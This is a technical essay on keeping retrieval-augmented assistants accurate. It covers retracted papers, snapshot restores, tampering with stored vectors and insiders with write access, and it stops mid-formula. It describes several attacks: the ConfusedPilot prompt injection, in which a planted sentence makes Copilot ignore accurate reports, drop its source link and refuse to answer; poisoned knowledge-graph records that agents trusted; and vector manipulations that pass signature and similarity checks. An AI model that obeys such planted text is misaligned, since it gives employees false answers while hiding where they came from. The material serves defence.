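If the model that writes the answer recognised a retracted paper, it could warn the user. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three models could recognise retracted articles without internet access: GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. Each received the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that had attracted wide attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models could have learned about the retractions from that data.

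The models answered that 82–88% of these articles had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, their detailed explanations were usually wrong. In many replies they said only that nothing in the text indicated a retraction, so they seem to have done no more than search the abstract for a notice.

In a comparison set of 34,070 other articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers based on the full text. The set accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED", and the models were right about these in eight of nine cases. A clear label in the text works much better than the model's memory, at least when the question is about retraction.

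Thelwall also asked the models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. The models reported such errors in 58–100% of the articles, depending on the journal and model, so their assessments can't replace a retraction check either. Larger models may identify more retractions than these three did, but no model's training data can include retractions that happened after its training.

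In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three public chatbots about 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answers on the retracted paper 74 times and mentioned the retraction in just under two-thirds of those cases. Grok 3 did so 69 times and mentioned the retraction in fewer than half of them. DeepSeek-v3 avoided nearly all the retracted papers only because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. Public chatbots can often search the web, so these results may reflect both training data and retrieval. The questions also asked which study had reached a given conclusion, so naming the retracted paper with a warning was a correct answer.

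### Tools that retrieve papers

A retrieval system can look up a retraction instead of relying on the model's memory, but only if its document store contains that information. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most-cited retracted articles and the five most recently retracted ones. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the subject, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

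ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 articles. The other general-purpose tools did so for between 4 and 7 articles. The specialised tools for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any article.

This scoring is strict, since one vague answer fails the whole set and wording such as "heavily criticised" counted as wrong. The overviews are closer to what an employee would ask for. In them, the tools presented the retracted article without a warning for 2 to 8 of the 15 topics, and the three research tools did so for 6 to 8. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that those three tools may rely on databases that their makers don't regularly update from sources of retraction notices, although the test could not establish the cause. Because the test covered 15 articles and used tools from 2025, the ranking matters less than the finding that specialised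 search gave no protection by itself.

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after test of adding retraction data. In June 2025, reporters asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch, a hand-compiled database. In August, it cited 5 of the 21.

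One test before and one after is weak evidence, especially since Consensus was the least consistent tool in the experiment by Labenbacher and colleagues, where repeating a question changed the rating about a quarter of the time. Still, that inconsistency would not easily explain a fall from 18 to 5. The remaining five mean that either the combined sources missed some retractions or the tool found them and cited the papers anyway.

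Little-known retractions are harder for the tools to detect. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian Tay compared how tools handled a famous retracted paper and one that a journal had quietly withdrawn in 2021. Ai2's tool mentioned the famous retraction, probably because other articles discussed it, but summarised the other paper without a warning. Another tool, Undermind, detected a retraction only when the word appeared in the paper's title in its database.

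Tay also uploaded PDFs to several chatbots and research tools, which is close to what the finance department did. None of them detected the retraction when the PDF had no mark. Even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" in bold letters across the whole page, they gave no warning unless the user asked about it. Some tools displayed the retraction correctly in their search results but left it out of the written answer. A label in the store is therefore useful only if the software acts on it.

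### Checking papers against retraction records

The most reliable key for this check is the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers assign to each paper. At intake, a program can extract the DOI from the PDF and look it up. Tay points out that the Retraction Watch database is free to download or query, so checking even 30,000 papers costs very little. The program has to confirm that the DOI belongs to the paper itself and not to one in its reference list. Comparing titles as well helps with that, and it may catch an earlier preprint, a version posted online before publication, often under a different identifier.

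The same lookup should then run on a schedule over every paper in the store. A monthly run finds a retraction about two weeks after it appears in the database, on average, and an annual run about six months after. The lookup can't check a paper without an identifier, so a staff member should either find its DOI or leave the paper out.

No single database of retracted papers is complete. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive one would need more resources than anyone has, because accurate entries require work by hand. Publishers also use different labels, including "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern", for problems that vary widely in seriousness. A sensible rule is to combine several sources, remove papers that any of them lists as retracted, and send papers with other labels to someone who can judge the problem, since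 a correction may only fix a misspelt name.

The operator of a travel assistant should remove retracted papers by default, because users want advice, not the history of a dispute. A research department may need to keep retracted papers. In that case, Tay recommends that ordinary software, not the language model, add the word "retracted" to the citation, and that the model receive the retraction notice with the passage. The citation then shows the retraction even if the model doesn't mention it, as often happened in the tests.

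Reviews and guidelines need a separate step, since checking their own DOIs won't show whether they relied on a retracted trial. A program could look up every paper in their reference lists, but flagging every document that cites a retracted trial would mostly produce false alarms. The 1,330 retracted trials that Xu and colleagues followed had 82,398 citations, but only 847 reviews had pooled their data, or about one review per hundred citations. Limiting the search to systematic reviews and guidelines, and starting with those that pool only a few trials, would give a medically trained reviewer a much shorter list to check.

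## Restores from backups and snapshots

When a company deletes a retracted paper from its vector store, the paper remains in earlier backups and snapshots. Restoring one of them brings the paper back, usually without the checks a newly downloaded paper would go through.

Companies save these copies, or snapshots, to recover from failed disks, bad software updates and ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays). Suppose the travel assistant's store makes a snapshot every night. On 10 June the administrator discovers that a faulty update has been corrupting the store for a week, and loads the snapshot from 1 June. The assistant is answering questions again within an hour. But a restore can contaminate a store by bringing back entries that staff had deleted or corrected, by bringing back false content that nobody had noticed, or by loading a snapshot that someone has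 altered.

### What a snapshot holds

| Part | What it contains | What a restore can bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The chunks | Deleted or superseded passages |
| Vectors | The numbers computed from each chunk | Vectors that somebody altered, or that an older embedding model produced |
| Index | Structures that make the search fast | Links that steer a search past the right entry |
| Metadata | Author, dates, expiry, trust label | Old labels, such as "current" on an expired policy |
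| Permissions | Users and their roles | Accounts that the company has since closed |

Products differ in how much of this they save. Qdrant, a widely used vector database, saves a collection (a named group of entries) with its settings, metadata and all its entries, according to Qdrant's *Snapshots*. Its snapshots also include the search index, because building an index for a large collection can take a while, according to a Qdrant tutorial. They leave out aliases, the alternative names applications use to find a collection. On a cluster of several machines, each machine needs its own snapshot.

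Weaviate, another vector database, can save users and roles in its backups, but a restore omits them unless the administrator asks for them, according to its *Backups* documentation. Restoring them can reactivate the account of a contractor who has left since the backup was made. If they are omitted on a new server, somebody has to set the permissions again by hand, and during an outage that person may give too many people write access.

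A restore skips most checks, such as filters for hidden instructions and approval by a document's owner, because these happen when a document is first processed. A restore copies finished entries straight into the database, which is much faster than processing the documents again. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) compared the documentation of six vector databases and the search library FAISS and found that none had a built-in check on the content or origin of vectors, although an operator can add one.

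### Deleted entries that come back

Suppose finance deleted the 2023 travel policy, with its €140 hotel cap, on 3 June. Restoring the 1 June snapshot on 10 June brings the policy back, so the system may again retrieve the old cap instead of the current one. If staff delete or correct 20 entries a day, restoring a nine-day-old snapshot undoes 180 of these changes.

After a restore, connectors may not replace the documents missing from the vector store. Many connectors keep a list of the files they have already copied and fetch only new or changed ones. If that list is stored outside the vector store, the restore doesn't reset it. For example, a policy that finance added on 5 June, after the backup was taken, is missing from the restored store, but the connector skips it because the file is still on its list. The policy stays missing until somebody edits it or runs a full re-index.

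Restoring one department's data can also undo another's corrections. In Weaviate, several tenants (departments or customers whose data the database keeps apart) can share a collection, but an administrator can restore only the whole collection. Recovering a file for human resources would bring back whatever finance had deleted since the backup. Weaviate advises anyone who needs to restore tenants individually to give each one its own collection.

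When an administrator loads a Qdrant snapshot onto a machine that already holds data, Qdrant keeps the existing data by default wherever the two conflict. This protects recent corrections, but contaminated entries may remain when an administrator loads a clean snapshot to remove them. The alternative setting keeps the snapshot's data instead, which removes the contamination but also undoes the corrections. With the default, loading a snapshot into a new collection leaves the collection empty, so an administrator who has just seen that happen will probably switch to the other setting, perhaps without thinking about what it overwrites.

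### How long to keep snapshots

A snapshot only helps against contamination if the company made it before the contamination arrived. Suppose someone plants the false €400 hotel cap and nobody notices for 45 days. The company makes a snapshot every night and deletes each one after 30 days. The oldest remaining snapshot dates from 15 days after the false cap arrived, so every remaining snapshot contains it.

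Let D be the number of days between the arrival of the contamination and its discovery, I the number of days between snapshots, and R the number of days the company keeps each one. The last clean snapshot is between D and D + I days old when somebody discovers the problem. Therefore:

- if R < D, no clean snapshot remains
- if R ≥ D + I, at least one remains
- in between, it depends on when in the cycle the contamination arrived

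Automatic deletion of old snapshots also continues until somebody stops it. If that takes H days, the company needs to keep snapshots for R ≥ D + I + H days. With a 45-day delay (D), daily snapshots (I = 1) and three days to react (H), it needs to keep them for at least 49 days.

Keeping some copies for longer is cheaper than keeping every copy for longer.

| Schedule | Copies kept | Longest discovery delay it is sure to cover |
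|---|---|---|
| Daily, kept 30 days | 30 | 29 days |
| Daily, kept 90 days | 90 | 89 days |
| Daily for 30 days, plus monthly for a year | 42 | 334 days |

The mixed schedule needs fewer than half as many copies as 90 daily ones and covers a much longer delay, but the last clean copy may be older. After a 45-day delay, the last clean monthly snapshot could be 76 days old, so the company would have to reapply up to 76 days of legitimate changes.

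Some intrusions are discovered too late for any reasonable backup schedule to help. The intruders in Starwood's network went unnoticed for about 1,500 days. After a delay that long, a clean copy of a company's travel rules would be four years old and too outdated to use. The company would have to rebuild the store from original documents or remove the bad entries one by one.

In *Data Integrity*, a practical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on recovering from ransomware and other damage to data, McBride, Ekstrom and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as a return to the "last known good" state. Their laboratory system combined protected storage and backups with logs and file monitoring, because the logs show when a change happened and therefore which backup predates it. They warn that a backup made after the damage keeps the damaged data.

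One of the guide's test cases is similar to a changed hotel cap. A malicious program replaces numbers and common words in a folder of text files, and the monitoring software reports which files changed, when, and under which user's account. This works well when a program rewrites hundreds of files, but a false policy saved through an ordinary account looks like a normal edit in the log. The guide also starts from the point where the organisation has already detected the damage, so it doesn't cover how to reduce D.

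Incremental backups make surviving copies harder to count. To save space, each one stores only the files that have changed and points to an earlier backup for the rest. In Weaviate, a restore fetches the unchanged files from that earlier backup. Thirty incremental backups may all depend on one base copy, so altering or deleting it can affect them all. The company should keep a base copy for at least as long as any backup that refers to it.

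### Signed snapshots with the wrong vectors

Snapshots are usually stored in ordinary files or cloud storage, outside the database's access controls. Qdrant saves them on the server's local disk by default. Anyone who can write to the snapshot folder can replace a snapshot without a database account.

When the company digitally signs a snapshot with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file has been changed or replaced since. But the signature doesn't show that the vectors inside were computed from the text beside them. If an insider tampers with the vectors before the company signs, the signature is still valid.

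In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured this gap for small offline devices that receive signed packages of text and vectors. A snapshot has the same structure. A checker can recompute each vector from its text and compare it with the stored one, but the two rarely match exactly because processors round numbers differently and many databases compress their vectors. The checker therefore accepts any stored vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least a threshold τ.

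That threshold tells an attacker how far they can move a vector. A cosine similarity of τ corresponds to an angle of arccos τ, so with τ = 0.99 a vector can turn by 8.1 degrees and still pass. Whether this is enough depends on the margin of the question:

m(q) = angle from q to the nearest other chunk − angle from q to the correct chunk

An attacker who turns the nearest other chunk's vector towards the question by more than m(q) puts that chunk first. The share of questions open to this, which Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the hijack rate, is:

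HR(τ) = (number of questions with m(q) < arccos τ) / (number of questions)

This is called the margin law. For example, suppose three questions are each 30 degrees from their correct chunk, and an attacker can turn a vector by 8.1 degrees.

| Question about | Nearest other chunk | Margin | Angle after the attack | Attacker's chunk comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel cap | 32° | 2° | 23.9° | Yes |
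| Meal allowance | 36° | 6° | 27.9° | Yes |
| Visa fees | 41° | 11° | 32.9° | No |

Two of the three margins are below 8.1 degrees, so HR(0.99) is 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.999 allows a turn of only 2.6 degrees, and HR falls to 33%. A company can calculate HR from its own vectors and a log of real questions, without running an attack.

Margins are small in practice. On SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the median margin was 5.2 degrees with one embedding model (BGE-M3) and 7.4 degrees with another (MiniLM).

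| Threshold τ | Angle allowed | BGE-M3, attacker knows the question | BGE-M3, attacker knows only similar questions | MiniLM, attacker knows the question | MiniLM, attacker knows only similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 25% | 5% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 75% | 22% | 55% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 99.6% | 62% | 92% | 31% |

These rates cover only questions for which the correct passage ranked first before the attack, which were 78% of all questions for BGE-M3 and 70% for MiniLM. At a threshold of 0.99, the exposure across all questions is therefore about 58% rather than 75% for BGE-M3, and about 38% rather than 55% for MiniLM. Each rate also counts questions that an attacker could target one at a time, and the law doesn't show that one altered store could mislead all of them at once.

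Ranking first also matters less in a system that retrieves five chunks, because the correct passage would often still reach the model in second place. But the law assumes that the attacker moves only one vector. An attacker who also rotated the correct chunk's vector away from the question's would have twice the angle to work with.

### Compressed stores and the fall in correct answers

Compressing the vectors makes the comparison much weaker. To save memory, a database may store each number at low precision, or use product quantisation, which cuts a vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the closest entry from a fixed list called the codebook. The stored vector can be tens of degrees from the original, so a checker has to either accept differences that large or raise false alarms.

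Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built FAISS indexes over 57,638 documents from a collection of financial questions and answers. They set the tolerance just wide enough to accept every legitimate vector. With 8-bit numbers, the tolerance was 0.57 degrees, and 8.3% of questions were at risk according to the margin law. With product quantisation, it was 38 degrees, and all questions were at risk.

They then attacked the product-quantisation index. For each of 60 questions, they took an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its stored codes to raise its score. All 60 altered entries passed the check, and for 25% of the questions the document moved into first place. This rate was well below 100%, mainly because the attack was harder than the one in the margin law. It started from a more distant document and could use only entries in the codebook. The sample was small, and the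 95% confidence interval was 16% to 37%.

A separate test measured the effect on answers, using a language model with three billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The attacker added one chunk to the prompt's source material, stating that the requested information was not in the collection, and gave it a vector that would bring it into the top three results. The checker accepted differences of up to 25.3 degrees, a tolerance based on how much one embedding model's vectors changed when the Pi computed them at reduced precision.

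The note reached the model for 94 of 100 questions. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. With a threshold of 0.999, the note reached the model for only 2% of questions, and correct answers stayed at 74%. A larger model might have ignored the note more often, but it could not have used a correct passage that the note had pushed out of the prompt.

For compressed stores, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose code-level verification, which compares the codes instead of the approximate vectors. The checker recomputes the vector from the text, compresses it with the same codebook, and requires the resulting codes to match the stored ones.

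Rounding differences between machines cause few problems because each code covers a range of values. Suppose one code covers 0.40 to 0.50 and the next covers 0.50 to 0.60. If two machines compute 0.4299999 and 0.4300001, both get the first code. If the checker computes 0.4999999, it accepts either code because the value is so close to the boundary. It then stores its own code, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the other one. An attacker who needs 0.53 where the correct value is 0.43 fails the check.

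This check detected all 60 altered entries. Exact matching alone would have rejected up to 9% of unaltered vectors in the 8-bit format, but with the allowance for values near a boundary, every unaltered vector in the samples passed on three types of computer. The width of the allowance was set from the same samples, so another company would need to measure its own.

The method also needs a trustworthy codebook, but after a restore the codebook may come from the snapshot being tested. The company should keep a separate copy of the codebook, or at least its hash. The check also doesn't cover the links in graph indexes, a common type of search index. An administrator who distrusts a snapshot should discard its index and build a new one, even though rebuilding takes up some of the time the snapshot saved.

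### What a VectorPin signature proves

A signature on each entry shows whether the entry has changed since it was signed, and checking it is faster than recomputing the vector. Wanger proposes a format for these signatures called VectorPin. After the embedding model produces a vector, the software signs a short record containing a hash of the text, a hash of the vector, the model's name and the date. If any number in the vector later changes, the vector's hash no longer matches the signed one.

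Wanger designed the signature scheme after studying how an insider could hide stolen data in vectors by altering them slightly. In tests on five embedding models and more than 26,000 chunks, statistical detectors did no better than chance against small rotations. Checking a signature is therefore more reliable than searching for unusual vectors, but it proves only that the entry is the one somebody signed.

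| What is wrong with a restored entry | Does the VectorPin check find it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed the vector after signing | Yes |
| Somebody changed the text after signing | Yes, if the checker also supplies the text |
| A stranger signed the entry | Yes |
| The text was false when the company signed it | No |
| An insider controlled the signing and chose the vector | No |
| Somebody copied a whole signed entry to another place in the store | Only if the signature includes the optional entry and collection numbers |
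| The company deleted the entry after making the snapshot | No |
| Somebody removed a valid entry from the snapshot | No |

The last two rows are inferences from how the format works, and they matter most for restores. The 2023 travel policy had a valid signature when finance deleted it, and the signature is still valid when a restore brings the policy back. To find missing or outdated entries, the company also needs a list of what the store should contain.

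VectorPin also has a quick check that verifies only the signature, without comparing the vector or text with their hashes. A restored snapshot needs the full check, since the quick one would pass an entry whose vector somebody had replaced. A store that keeps only compressed codes can't supply the exact vector for the comparison, so the company would have to keep the original vectors elsewhere or use code-level verification.

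Wanger recommends checking every stored vector nightly or hourly, partly to catch changes that arrive through restored backups. The company should remove any entry that fails the check from the searchable store until it has ingested the entry again from the source document. The claim that VectorPin catches every alteration after signing is based on its design, not on a trial in a working company, but the reasoning is sound as long as the private key stays secret.

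### Flaws in the restore functions

The software that loads a snapshot can itself be vulnerable. It unpacks a file, often with broad rights on the server, and several products have failed to limit where the contents could go, a flaw called path traversal. In a closely related flaw, improper link resolution, the software follows file-system links that point outside the intended folder.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67818* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in Weaviate's restores and rates it 7.2 out of 10. It lists all versions before 1.33.4 as affected, but the company also patched the 1.30, 1.31 and 1.32 series (Andreou, *Weaviate security release*, 2025), so an older series can be safe if it has the update. The Qdrant flaws date from 2024 and now matter mainly to companies that run very old installations. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3584* (2024), SentinelOne's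 *CVE-2024-3829* and the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-2221* (2024) describe them.

| Flaw | Function | Class | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67818 | Weaviate, restoring a backup | Path traversal | 1.33.4, or the patches for 1.30–1.32 |
| CVE-2024-3584 | Qdrant, uploading a snapshot | Path traversal | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2024-3829 | Qdrant, recovering a snapshot | Improper link resolution | 1.9.0 |
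| CVE-2024-2221 | Qdrant, uploading a snapshot | Path traversal and unrestricted file upload | Patch available |

Administrators sometimes install an old version of the database to read an old backup, which brings back that version's flaws. Updating the database before restoring is safer. Weaviate requires the update for versions up to 1.23.12, because restoring with them can corrupt data.

### A restore procedure

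NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to check backups for signs of compromise and corruption before using them, and to check the restored systems again and fix the cause of the incident before putting them back into service. It doesn't mention vector stores, and security teams don't normally look for evidence like a false hotel cap. There seems to be no public case of a restore contaminating a RAG system, so the steps below combine NIST's advice with the experiments above. Nobody has tested them as a whole.

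Before anything goes wrong, the company should put at least some snapshots on write-once storage, where nobody can change or delete them until a set date. McBride and colleagues used disks that lock their contents permanently. The company can't clean a contaminated write-once copy, so it needs a separate record of which copies are bad.

Signatures, hashes and a deletion log should be stored outside the database, under accounts that the database's administrators don't control. If the log is in the database, restoring the database also restores an old version of the log. Each line of the log should record the source document, its hash, the date and the reason for the deletion. A database entry number alone isn't enough, because the numbers may change when somebody re-chunks the document.

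When a restore becomes necessary, the administrator should:

1. Pause the connectors and the automatic deletion of old snapshots.
2. Find out when the contamination or damage began, from the logs and provenance records, and choose the newest snapshot from before that date.
3. Decide whether to restore at all. If only a few entries are bad, removing them from the live store (covered under tracing and removal) loses less.
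4. Update the database software, check the snapshot's signature, and load it into a quarantine index on a machine that the assistant doesn't use.
5. Compare the entries with the outside list of what the store held on that date, then apply every deletion and correction made since.
6. Repeat the lookup for retracted papers.
7. Recompute a sample of the vectors, and all of them if any fail.
8. Ask a fixed set of questions with known answers, including the hotel cap, and have the document owners look at any that changed.
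9. Review the users and roles, switch the assistant to the restored index, and run a full re-index with the connectors.

In Qdrant, the assistant can keep using the same alias while the administrator loads the snapshot into a collection with another name, tests it, and then points the alias to that collection.

The size of the sample in step 7 depends on what the company wants to find. If a share p of the entries is wrong, a random sample of n contains at least one with probability:

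1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries have been altered, a sample of 300 includes at least one of them 95% of the time. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting large-scale damage, such as a snapshot taken before a change of embedding model, or the flood of central vectors in the Black-Hole attack. Like random spot checks for planted text, it will almost never find a handful of altered entries, so the company should recompute every vector for payment details, expense limits and similar subjects.

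The comparison also needs a strict threshold. For full-precision vectors from the same model, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured a difference of at most 0.04 degrees between two types of processor. A threshold at that level left at most 5.5% of questions exposed in any of their five collections, and at most 1.2% excluding exact duplicates. A difference of several degrees means that something has changed, possibly only the model version.

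Recomputing every embedding is often practical. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis embedded the 57,638 documents with the small model in 277 seconds on a laptop's main processor, a rate of about 80 minutes per million documents of similar length. The larger model took 966 seconds for 5,000 documents, or more than two days per million. A company could restore its most sensitive collections first, recompute those in full, and leave the rest in quarantine while the job runs.

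The team restoring a snapshot should compare the old vectors with the new ones before discarding the old ones. Replacing them without this check would repair the store but hide any tampering, and whoever did it might still have access to the next snapshot.

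## Employees, contractors and other accounts with write access

Anyone who can change the document store, or a folder it indexes, can change the assistant's answers without breaking into anything. A company usually has many more accounts with this access than it has database administrators. Cleaning the store after a restore achieves little if the person who altered it still has a working account.

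### Who can write

| Writer | How their text reaches the travel assistant | What usually goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy editors in finance | They save a new version of the official policy | Whether the new figure is right |
| Any employee whose shared folder the connector visits | They save notes, drafts and old copies | Whether the file was meant as guidance |
| Contractors | They edit shared files during a project | Whether they still need access |
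| Former employees | Their accounts stay open by mistake | Whether anyone still uses the account |
| Customers | The connector indexes their support tickets and uploads | Whether a sentence is a customer's claim or the company's reply |
| Service accounts | Connectors and scripts write directly to the store | Which person started the change |
| AI agents | They save summaries and reports in indexed folders | Whether the material they summarised was sound |

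An acquisition adds the other company's accounts to this list, and customers' uploads can contain the same kinds of hidden text as web pages.

A bad entry from any of these accounts can come from malice, a mistake or a stolen password, and the remedies differ. Clear file names and training reduce mistakes, and stronger login checks make stolen passwords less useful, but none of these measures stops an employee who wants to overcharge the company.

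Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Misuse of legitimate access accounted for 3% of them, down from 7% a year earlier, and errors for 8%, down from 12%. Attackers got in with stolen credentials in 13% of the remaining breaches. People inside the organisation were responsible for 5% of breaches in manufacturing, 12% in finance, 19% in healthcare and 22% in education. Outside suppliers played a part in 48% of all breaches, but that includes flaws in suppliers' software and services, so it doesn't measure how contractors behave.

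These figures are weak evidence of how often insiders alter data. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person received data, so its breach count would leave out an employee who only changed a hotel cap.

A recent case, which did not involve RAG, shows how much damage an insider can do with one forgotten account. The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a contractor that hosts data for US government agencies. Opexus fired both in a video call but closed only Sohaib's account. Over the next 56 minutes, Muneeb deleted around 96 databases and destroyed logs, according to Information Age's *Double trouble*. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb had locked other users out and begun deleting within six minutes. In May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud. Muneeb signed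 a plea deal, which he has since tried to withdraw.

A company soon notices 96 missing databases, but somebody with the same access could have changed one bank account number in one document, and the change might have gone unnoticed for months.

### What file permissions leave out

File permissions determine who may open a file and who may edit it. Suppose a salesperson saves a file called "Hotel costs", which gives the cap as €400, in a folder that all staff can read. Permissions stop the salesperson from editing the finance department's policy, but they don't stop the assistant from using the salesperson's file. Without the assistant, a colleague would have to find the file, open it and see who wrote it. Once the connector has indexed it, its text can shape the answer to anybody who asks about hotels.

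Many systems filter retrieved chunks so that employees receive only text from files they are allowed to read. This protects confidential files, but it doesn't help here because everyone can open the salesperson's file. Sharing a file more widely lets its contents reach more people's answers.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. The salesperson has no authority to publish a travel policy, but colleagues who trust the assistant will treat the €400 figure as official policy.

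### ConfusedPilot: one employee's file in everyone's answers

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem in Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's own documents. The researchers invented a company that kept its files in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. A regional manager wrote an accurate report of rising jacket sales. A saleswoman, who had no permission to edit anyone else's documents, saved a false report of falling sales, and a director asked Copilot how sales were going.

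The false report had little effect on its own. Copilot described and linked to both reports, so the director could see that they disagreed and who had written each. The saleswoman then added a sentence instructing the model to disregard other documents, and Copilot gave only the false version. A second instruction removed the link to the source. A third made the subject look confidential, and Copilot refused to answer questions about it, even though the accurate report was still available.

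These changes took effect once Copilot had indexed the new file. The first instruction worked after 74 seconds with 100 accurate documents on the subject and one false document, and after 336 seconds with 500 accurate and five false documents.

After the saleswoman deleted the false report, Copilot kept repeating its figures for about 42 seconds because it was still using an indexed copy, and it cited a link that no longer worked. When she removed only the false text and kept the file, the figures lasted about 74 seconds. Anyone who asked during those periods got a false answer and could no longer inspect its source. The delay would be longer in a system that updates its index less often, such as one that crawls forum comments weekly.

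False figures can last much longer if someone saves an answer as a new document. Suppose the director's assistant copies Copilot's reply into a strategy memo. Copilot can index the memo, whose author is an honest employee, and retrieve it after the saleswoman has deleted her report. An AI agent that writes its own summaries into an indexed folder can have the same effect without anyone copying the text.

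RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that one employee could do this in 2024 and measured how quickly the answers changed, but they did not measure how often the attack succeeded over many attempts.

Dark Reading's *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems* (2024) reported the researchers as saying that Microsoft had been responsive about finding practical mitigations. Spark Research Lab's *ConfusedPilot* page recommends Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which screens prompts and documents for attacks, and Purview, which can separate groups of data and flag risky insiders. Customers have to set up both themselves. Neither source describes a specific change to how Copilot chooses between documents, so it is unclear how much of the 2024 behaviour remains. The researchers also saw the problem in systems built on other companies' models.

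### Oracle Poisoning: a database that every user could edit

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a working knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and the relations between them as links. Its nodes, about 42 million of them, described a large body of software, including which functions call which others. AI agents looked up records with exact queries instead of vector search, so a false record didn't have to compete for a place in the top k. The access problem is the same as in RAG with vectors, though. The agents' tools all used a shared database session that did not enforce separate rights for each user, so anybody who could log in could add or change records.

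The researchers tried six kinds of false record and undid their changes afterwards. Five kinds required a total of 19 new nodes, and the sixth changed only the properties of an existing node. In the main example, they added false records of a chain of three functions, one of which supposedly removed dangerous commands from users' input before it reached a database. The software had no such function. An agent that had been unable to confirm any protection before the change concluded afterwards that the risk appeared to be mitigated.

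They then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly whether the software was protected, 30 times each. One run timed out, and the models accepted the false record in the other 269. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats in six of its 30 runs, and counting those as doubtful would lower its acceptance rate to 80%. Acceptance rates were much lower under other conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the model trusted the false record |
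|---|---|
| Direct question, plausible record | 100% on all nine models |
| Open-ended request to analyse the software's security | 3%, 7% and 55% on three models |
| Record with a suspicious name | 0% on three models |
| Reasonable name, but other warning signs | 15–32% on three models |
| Record that recommends obviously unsafe code | 0–20% on three models |
| Plausible record, and the agent can also search the source code | 0–25% on three models |

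Employees mostly ask a travel assistant direct questions, and €400 is a plausible hotel cap, so the top row is the relevant one. But the 100% figure may be too high for ordinary RAG. GPT-5.1 accepted the false record every time it arrived as a tool call result, but rejected it every time it appeared in the prompt as ordinary text, which is how many RAG systems supply chunks. All nine models tested are also older than the current ones.

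Telling the models to verify everything had no effect. A general request to reconsider made them just as suspicious of accurate data as of false data. The agents could spot a new record when they also had an earlier copy of the graph, but they accepted a change to an existing record in 97–100% of runs, because developers routinely change records.

Access to the source code helped because it was a second source that contradicted the graph. That test had only ten runs per model, and company records seldom provide evidence as clear as the code search, which showed that the function did not exist.

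The most dependable fix was to make the agents' database session read-only, which removed that write path regardless of the model's output. This fix doesn't cover administrators or the program that loads new data. When the researchers later rechecked the system, the shared session still allowed changes.

### One changed number in an official document

An insider with editing rights can also change an official document directly. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) tested this by changing single figures in US government guidance, such as raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The insider has valid credentials, so the altered document gets a valid signature. Its embedding also barely changes. When one deduction was raised by $50,000, the embeddings of the old and new passages had a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

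Many embedding models average the representations of all the tokens in a passage. If t of n tokens change, and B is the largest change in any one token's representation, then:

distance between the old and new vectors ≤ (t / n) × B

Changing one token in a 200-token passage moves the vector by at most B/200, however large the change in euros. The proof assumes that the other tokens' representations stay the same. This is not quite true of modern models, but Patil's measurements on 174 altered passages agree with the bound.

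Patil's system extracts the amounts from each passage and compares them with the same amounts in other passages. It caught all 430 alterations in a collection of 2,742 passages from tax publications, while a vector-based check missed 82%. But Patil altered only 86 of the 199 kinds of figure in the collection, those that appeared in at least two passages. The comparison can't detect a change to a figure that appears once, and an insider who can edit both the travel policy and the FAQ can make them match.

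The test for false alarms is also weak, because it used Wikipedia passages that contained no such figures. A simpler part of the system, which flags any change made outside the usual update season, may suit a travel policy better. If finance revises its limits every January, a new hotel cap in August would need an explanation.

### Why MemSentry never quarantined an insider

Some security tools score each proposed entry by how far they trust its author. Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, built one for AI agents that keep a long-term memory. It accepts an entry, sends it to a person for review or quarantines it. With their settings, the risk score is:

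R = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30s + 0.20a + 0.15d + 0.10r

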